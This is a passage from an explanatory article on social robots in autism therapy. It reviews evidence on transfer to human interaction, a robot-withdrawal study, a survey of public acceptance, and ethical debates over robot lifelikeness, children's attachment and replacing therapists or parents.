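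The robot's clearest advantage was engagement. But a child who smiles at Nao may not smile more at other children, and the skill tests may not have measured how children behave with other people. Billing and colleagues write that the "interaction partner" ran these tests, meaning the robot in one group and the person in the other. If Nao tested the children it had taught, their scores show what they could do with Nao. The ADOS is better evidence of how children behave with people, because a human examiner administers it.

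### What happened when children lost their robot

In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether children who use a robot become more sociable with people. They recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had used Qrobot, a talking, penguin-shaped desktop robot, for no more than three months. They randomly assigned 20 families to keep the robot and 20 to put it away for eight weeks. There was no therapist or script, and the families who kept the robot used it as usual. The researchers obtained usable data on 19 children who had kept the robot and 18 who had not.

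| Average score | Kept the robot: start → 8 weeks | Robot removed: start → 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by a parent or guardian | 35.1 → 30.2 | 32.8 → 41.2 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes (out of 28) | 13.8 → 13.3 | 13.8 → 16.6 |
| Empathy, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.4 → 34.9 | 34.8 → 40.6 |
| Anxiety, rated by a parent or guardian (lower is better) | 37.8 → 32.6 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
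| Anxiety and depression, rated by the child (lower is better) | 64.0 → 40.2 | 69.2 → 68.8 |

Children who kept the robot became less anxious, while those who no longer had it improved on all three social measures. Every difference between the groups at eight weeks was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. One guardian said that a child could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. Another said that a boy began bringing picture books to his mother in the third week without the robot.

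Meng and colleagues suggest a "comfort trap", in which a predictable robot calms children but gives them less reason to practise with unpredictable people. They did not measure how much time the children spent with the robot or with other people, so this remains a hypothesis.

Extra attention from adults may explain part of the result more simply than the robot's absence does. Of the 18 families without the robot, 11 reported more activities led by a parent or other carer, such as reading or playing outside. Nine families also reported more time with tablets or television. Guardians knew which group they were in, and may have looked harder for social progress once the robot was gone. The eye-picture test is less open to that bias because the children took it themselves, but recognizing emotions in photographs is a different skill from responding to them in daily life, such as by comforting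 a crying sister.

The groups also differed at the start. Children in the removal group had a longer history of autism, an average of 20.8 months compared with 15.2, although adjusting for this and for age made little difference to the results. The anxiety scores are harder to explain. The children who kept their robot were continuing an existing routine, yet their own ratings of anxiety and depression fell by 37% in eight weeks. The ratings of those who lost it barely changed, though one would expect their anxiety to rise if the robot had been keeping it down. Many of the younger children also needed an adult to read the questions to them, and Meng and colleagues treat these ratings as exploratory.

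The study shows why more smiling and eye contact with a robot cannot replace a test with people. It does not show that DREAM's therapy failed to carry over to interactions with people, because Qrobot was a household companion that most families used nearly every day, whereas Nao ran a short course of exercises with therapists present. A test with people could be fairly simple. Some weeks after the last session, observers who don't know which treatment a child had could watch the child play with an unfamiliar adult or another child.

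Meng and colleagues also propose changing the robots so that they gradually shorten their sessions and end each activity by sending the child to a person, for example to tell a parent what the child noticed about a face. The researchers could not try this with Qrobot because it is a commercial product and they had no way to change its behavior.

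## What Vanderborght, parents and critics say about deception, attachment and replacing carers

In 2016 Vanderborght co-authored two articles on what people think of robots in autism therapy. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who worked on DREAM's ethics, led *A survey of expectations about the role of robots in robot-assisted therapy* (Coeckelbergh, Pop and colleagues, 2016), and Andreea Peca of Babeș-Bolyai University led the other. Richardson and Coeckelbergh (2017) explain in *Ethics white book for child-robot interaction for children with ASD* that both articles report the same study, so one cannot confirm the other.

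The white book is the report of DREAM's ethics team, which Coeckelbergh ran with Kathleen Richardson, his colleague at De Montfort University. It lists Vanderborght as a contributor, but it was mainly the team's work and not a position the whole project had agreed on.

### Who answered the survey

The researchers wanted to hear from parents and therapists in Romania, Belgium, the Netherlands and England. They invited people who had taken part in their earlier research, and posted messages on blogs, on Facebook and in the newsletters and websites of autism organizations. The online questionnaire was available in English, Romanian and Dutch, and included a one-minute video showing what a social robot is. Of the 416 participants, the researchers excluded 22 who had not finished. About 23% of the remaining 394 were parents of autistic children, 17% were therapists or teachers, and about 60% were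 neither.

Because the same people answered all the questions, a sample like this can show which ideas trouble people more than others. It is not representative enough to estimate what share of parents would accept a therapy robot. People who volunteer for such research, or who answer a questionnaire about robots, are probably keener on robots than most, and women, young adults and highly educated people were overrepresented.

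The project's own publications differ on whom its survey respondents represent. Richardson and Coeckelbergh compare them with the respondents to a 2012 Eurobarometer poll, in which 60% of EU citizens wanted to ban robots from the care of children, older people and disabled people. They conclude that the "autism community" is far more positive. But most of the project's respondents were neither parents nor therapists, and parents of autistic children were slightly less accepting than people with no involvement in autism (3.95 against 4.19 on a five-point scale). The Eurobarometer question was also about care in general, not help in therapy. *Robot-Enhanced Therapy* (Cao, Esteban and colleagues, 2019), an overview of DREAM that Vanderborght co-signed, cites the same two articles as evidence that the "general public" does not accept fully autonomous robots with children, but the sample is not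 good evidence about either the general public or the autism community.

These are the shares of respondents who found each idea ethically acceptable:

| Idea | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Using social robots in therapy for autistic children | 85% |
| Using them to monitor a child's progress and help with diagnosis | 84% |
| Letting the robot record and store information about the child | 78% |
| Making robots that look like animals | 74% |
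| Making robots that look like objects | 66% |
| Making robots that look like imaginary creatures | 63% |
| Making robots that look like humans | 55% |
| A child's seeing the robot as a friend | 43% |
| A child's becoming attached to the robot | 40% |

Some respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. On robots that look like humans, for example, 55% agreed and 21% disagreed, which leaves nearly a quarter.

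### Deception

The white book has no survey figure on deception itself. The closest results are the answers about appearance. Coeckelbergh and colleagues concluded from these that animal-like robots may cause fewer problems than very human ones, which would favour Probo over Nao. But a robot that looks like a sad animal can mislead a child into thinking it has feelings as easily as one that looks like a sad person.

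Vanderborght has described how robots create a false impression. According to Radio Raccoons' *Robots*, the notes to an episode of a Flemish technology podcast, he said in Dutch that robots seduce people with their human appearance. People begin to treat the robot socially, he said, although it is "just a piece of plastic with motors". He added that a robot always moves a little while it talks, which has no practical use but makes it livelier.

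He was talking about the humanoid robot Pepper and people in general, not children. But his group built the same effect into software for robots that work with autistic children. Richardson and Coeckelbergh quote a 2016 paper on that software, with Vanderborght as last author, as describing "an illusion of being alive". Cao and colleagues list blinking, tiny movements and shifts of gaze among the software's functions and call such behaviour essential in social robots.

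Vanderborght raised a practical problem in the podcast. Pepper has hands, so people expect it to bring them coffee, but it can't. He also mentioned Jibo, a home robot from MIT that attracted tens of millions of dollars but could not do what its makers had promised. He recommended "expectation management", in which designers consider what a robot's appearance leads people to expect and add functions step by step.

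This would correct false beliefs about what a robot can do, but not about what it feels. If Pepper could carry coffee, people would no longer be wrong about what its hands can do, but its little movements would still make it seem alive. Publicity can add to the confusion. When VUB announced an episode of the Eos podcast with Vanderborght, it claimed that robots can understand people and "even give us love". There is no sign that he chose those words, and they raise the kind of expectation he warned about.

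In *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, who work in computer science and law at the University of Manitoba, doubt that better information would solve the problem. They call social robots "fundamentally deceptive". A robot that holds someone's gaze seems to be paying attention when it is only tracking a face. People may respond to this even when they know how it works, much as filmgoers care about characters who do not exist. The paper cites an experiment in which people doing a dull task knew they could stop at any time, but nearly half carried on when a robot urged them to. This complicates informed consent, which requires people to understand the risks and decide freely as well as receive the facts.

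Berzuk and colleagues apply the argument to an earlier study in which an autistic boy spent about 15 minutes with a Nao. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than he did in class and made more eye contact with the robot than with his teacher. Berzuk and colleagues think it unlikely that an autistic child would grasp what such a robot can do. Children have told robots secrets that they would not tell an adult, without realizing that the machine may be recording them. A robot can close its eyes and keep watching through a camera elsewhere. A parent can consent for the child, but may have to accept the supplier's terms as they stand or give up something the child needs.

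This argument is legal and philosophical and includes no test of what autistic children understand about robots. Their ideas probably vary a good deal. DREAM's ethics team interviewed a boy who was wary of robots because he had seen violent ones in cartoons.

Telling the child is a simple remedy for part of the problem. Members of the public raised concerns about the hidden operator at a discussion the ethics team held in Leicester in February 2017. A therapist could introduce the operator, or explain that the robot is recording and who will see the recording. Some children might then lose interest in the robot, which would be useful to know.

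If Berzuk and colleagues are right about instinct, no explanation will stop a child from responding to a sad face, so the question is whether the response harms the child. Critics who wrote about robot companions in 2011 took this view. They accepted that people see human qualities in all sorts of objects and that it would be unreasonable to call all lifelike design unethical, but they objected to such design where it was likely to leave people worse off. By that standard, it is acceptable for Probo to look sad when the experimenter takes its food away, provided that this helps the child learn to comfort people, which experiments would have to test.

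### Attachment

Although 85% of the respondents accepted robots in therapy, only 43% were comfortable with a child seeing the robot as a friend, and 40% with a child becoming attached to it. Richardson and Coeckelbergh speculate that this is because people fear that the robot will replace human relationships, or that the child will be upset when it is no longer there.

Vanderborght co-authored the figures, but he gives no view of his own on children's attachment in the podcast notes, a 2024 interview with his university, or a recent opinion piece for the newspaper *De Tijd*, part of which VUB also published. The opinion piece is about how fast humanoid robots will improve, and it mentions children only in describing how hard it is to program a robot to tidy a child's bedroom.

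The parents the ethics team interviewed were less worried than the survey might suggest. Four were in Romania and had children receiving robot therapy, and eight were parents of autistic children in England. They did not fear that a robot would become more important to the child than they were. Most grouped robots with tablets, phones and computer games, and worried about children spending too long on such devices. The people at the Leicester discussion were more concerned, and talked about dependence and growing isolation. Both groups were small, and the Romanian parents had already agreed to the therapy, so parents with stronger objections would not have been among them.

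Children react to robots very differently. In *Effects of Parental Involvement in Robot-Assisted Autism Therapy*, one parent reported that a child adored the robot and "looked for the robot every day", while another parent's child was frightened at the first meeting and stayed frightened. An average engagement score would not show either reaction. Experts consulted for *Gender and diagnostic differences in children's preferences for social robot design* also named emotional dependency as a danger.

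Attachment is hard to avoid because the therapy depends on the child liking the robot. The researchers who tested Nao with the autistic boy mentioned the risks that a child might form a "permanent attachment" or come to prefer robots to people. Berzuk and colleagues add that the benefits may last only if the child keeps seeing the robot, which gives the bond more time to grow. They call such bonds parasocial, meaning that only one side has feelings.

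Losing an artificial companion can hurt. In 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, stopped it from having erotic conversations, and users were so distressed that the company posted information about suicide prevention. But this tells us little about how a five-year-old would react to the end of a course of therapy. The withdrawal study by Meng and colleagues provides more direct evidence. Autistic children's anxiety ratings barely changed after they lost their household robot. This is somewhat reassuring, although the average could have stayed stable even if a few children were very upset.

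How long a child spends with a robot probably makes a large difference. Some parents wondered how meeting a robot at an early age would affect a child's learning. Richardson and Coeckelbergh answered that DREAM's sessions were too short for this to be a problem "for now", but they wanted more study if robots became more sophisticated. The same reasoning may apply to attachment in a short course with a therapist in the room, but it gives little reassurance about a robot kept in the child's bedroom.

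Some writers see benefits in these bonds. *Children-Robot Friendship, Moral Agency, and Aristotelian Virtue Development* describes research in which children attributed feelings and intelligence to a robot called Robovie. It suggests that robots could keep children company where parents are busy and classrooms are overcrowded. A robot that stands in for busy parents would be doing part of their job. The paper also discusses the worry that such a friendship is deceptive.

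### Replacing therapists and parents

In the survey, 44% of respondents opposed using robots that replace therapists in teaching skills to autistic children, while 84% favoured a robot that supports the contact between therapist and child. Many also preferred a remotely operated robot to a fully automatic one. Remote operation keeps a human in charge, but if the operator is hidden, it also deceives the child about who is talking.

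Vanderborght co-authored two papers that take the same position on replacing therapists. In one, Coeckelbergh and colleagues advise against it and recommend supervised autonomy. In the other, which Richardson also co-authored, Cao and colleagues write that the therapist "is not replaced".

Cao and colleagues also interviewed four therapists who had used the DREAM system for about six months. They rated its usefulness at 4.1 out of 5 and said that it eased their workload by detecting the child's behaviour automatically. They wanted it to be more accurate and less complicated, and their scores for how easy it was to learn ranged from 2 to 5. This is weak evidence, because the team that built the system interviewed only four people, but none of the published answers suggests that the therapists felt pushed aside.

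When Vanderborght speaks for himself about replacing carers, he talks about other settings. In the 2024 interview with VUB, he said that robots in a care home could move patients and deliver meals and medication, "freeing up staff for human contact". He added that people must choose wisely what to automate, and that robots and humans will work together. In the podcast, he gave the example of a Brussels hospital where Pepper reminded visitors to wear masks after the volunteers who had done this went back to their jobs or studies. He said the reminder was boring for a person to repeat a thousand times a day, and he thought robots were well suited to very short exchanges in a familiar place. *Homo Roboticus*, a 2019 book of questions and answers from VUB Press, has a chapter called *Can a robot put your granny to bed?*, which, judging by its title, is also about older people.

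Vanderborght's argument for care homes does not apply as easily to autism therapy. In a care home, the robot brings the tray so that the nurse has time to talk. In DREAM's exercises the robot does much of the talking, so even with a therapist in the room it replaces some of the human contact he wants to protect. Defending this requires evidence that the child learns more that way or that the therapist uses the time for something better. The 2025 trials did not show that the clinic system reduced the number of staff needed.

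Richardson and Coeckelbergh discuss the cost of robot therapy. Some parents suspected that services favour technology because it needs fewer resources. The ethics team thought that robot therapy would probably cost more than ordinary therapy for now, since it needs equipment and an extra person to run it. But DREAM's project description, which they quote, expressed the hope that children would master skills "with less time and human resources". Researchers can want to save therapists' time without wanting to replace them, but a health service short of money may use robots to replace them anyway.

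Their deeper objection is to the reason for using robots at all. DREAM started from the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen's theory that autistic people are drawn to predictable systems, and inferred that autistic children prefer robots to humans. But during the experiments in Romania, the ethics team saw the children try to keep their parents close by. At a group in Leicester for adults with Asperger's, a diagnosis now included in autism, many members chose activities about getting on with other people. Some young adults there had wanted friends at school but were bullied and rejected. Richardson and Coeckelbergh suggest that such experiences could make a machine look like the preferred company. They warn that expecting autistic children to prefer robots "may be a disservice to them", because it could reduce investment in human help.

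These observations do not establish what autistic children prefer. Adults who join a social group are likely to be interested in socializing, and a child who wants his mother nearby may still find a robot easier to deal with than an unfamiliar therapist, which is the comparison that matters for DREAM. But the observations are a fair warning against assuming that all autistic children prefer robots, particularly as Probo's larger experiments found little difference between the robot and an adult. Vanderborght evidently did not see the warning as a criticism of his work, since in 2018 he co-signed an article led by Richardson that repeated it almost word for word.

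The white book also found that nobody had actively encouraged the roboticists to learn more about autism, and that they relied on one narrow model of it. Richardson and Coeckelbergh also object to the habit in computer science of comparing autistic people to machines, and cite another researcher's 2013 paper that called almost all robots "autistic". Engineers who start by thinking of a child as rather like a robot may too easily conclude that a robot is suitable company for the child.

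Other critics of DREAM later attacked the therapy itself. They argued that applied behaviour analysis trains an autistic child to look normal without asking why the child flaps his arms or withdraws, and that a robot with a small stock of responses makes this worse. Some parents in the white book also called the method "robotic", because it repeats and rewards the same behaviours. Much of this criticism would apply equally to a person following the same script, but the robot also has a limited ability to depart from the script when a child does something unexpected.

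A robot that stood in for a parent would raise a more serious problem. The critics of 2011 argued that a robot could not adequately replace a parent, even for teaching an infant to talk. An adult constantly judges how much a child has understood, makes their own language simpler or more complex to match, and keeps adapting as the child changes. The critics thought it would be extremely hard to write rules for a robot to do this. That part of the argument is weaker now, because today's language models can adjust how they speak without anyone writing such rules. But the critics' main point was that babies learn how to deal with people from the way their carers respond to them, and a baby who learns how to get a response from a machine may learn the wrong lesson.

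This objection applies to babies and infants who spend long periods with a robot. The same critics thought some contact with robots might even be useful for older children who already have secure bonds with their carers. The objection does not apply to the experiments with Probo and Nao, because the children were about three or older and met the robots in short sessions with adults present, but it would apply to selling a similar robot to parents as a babysitter.
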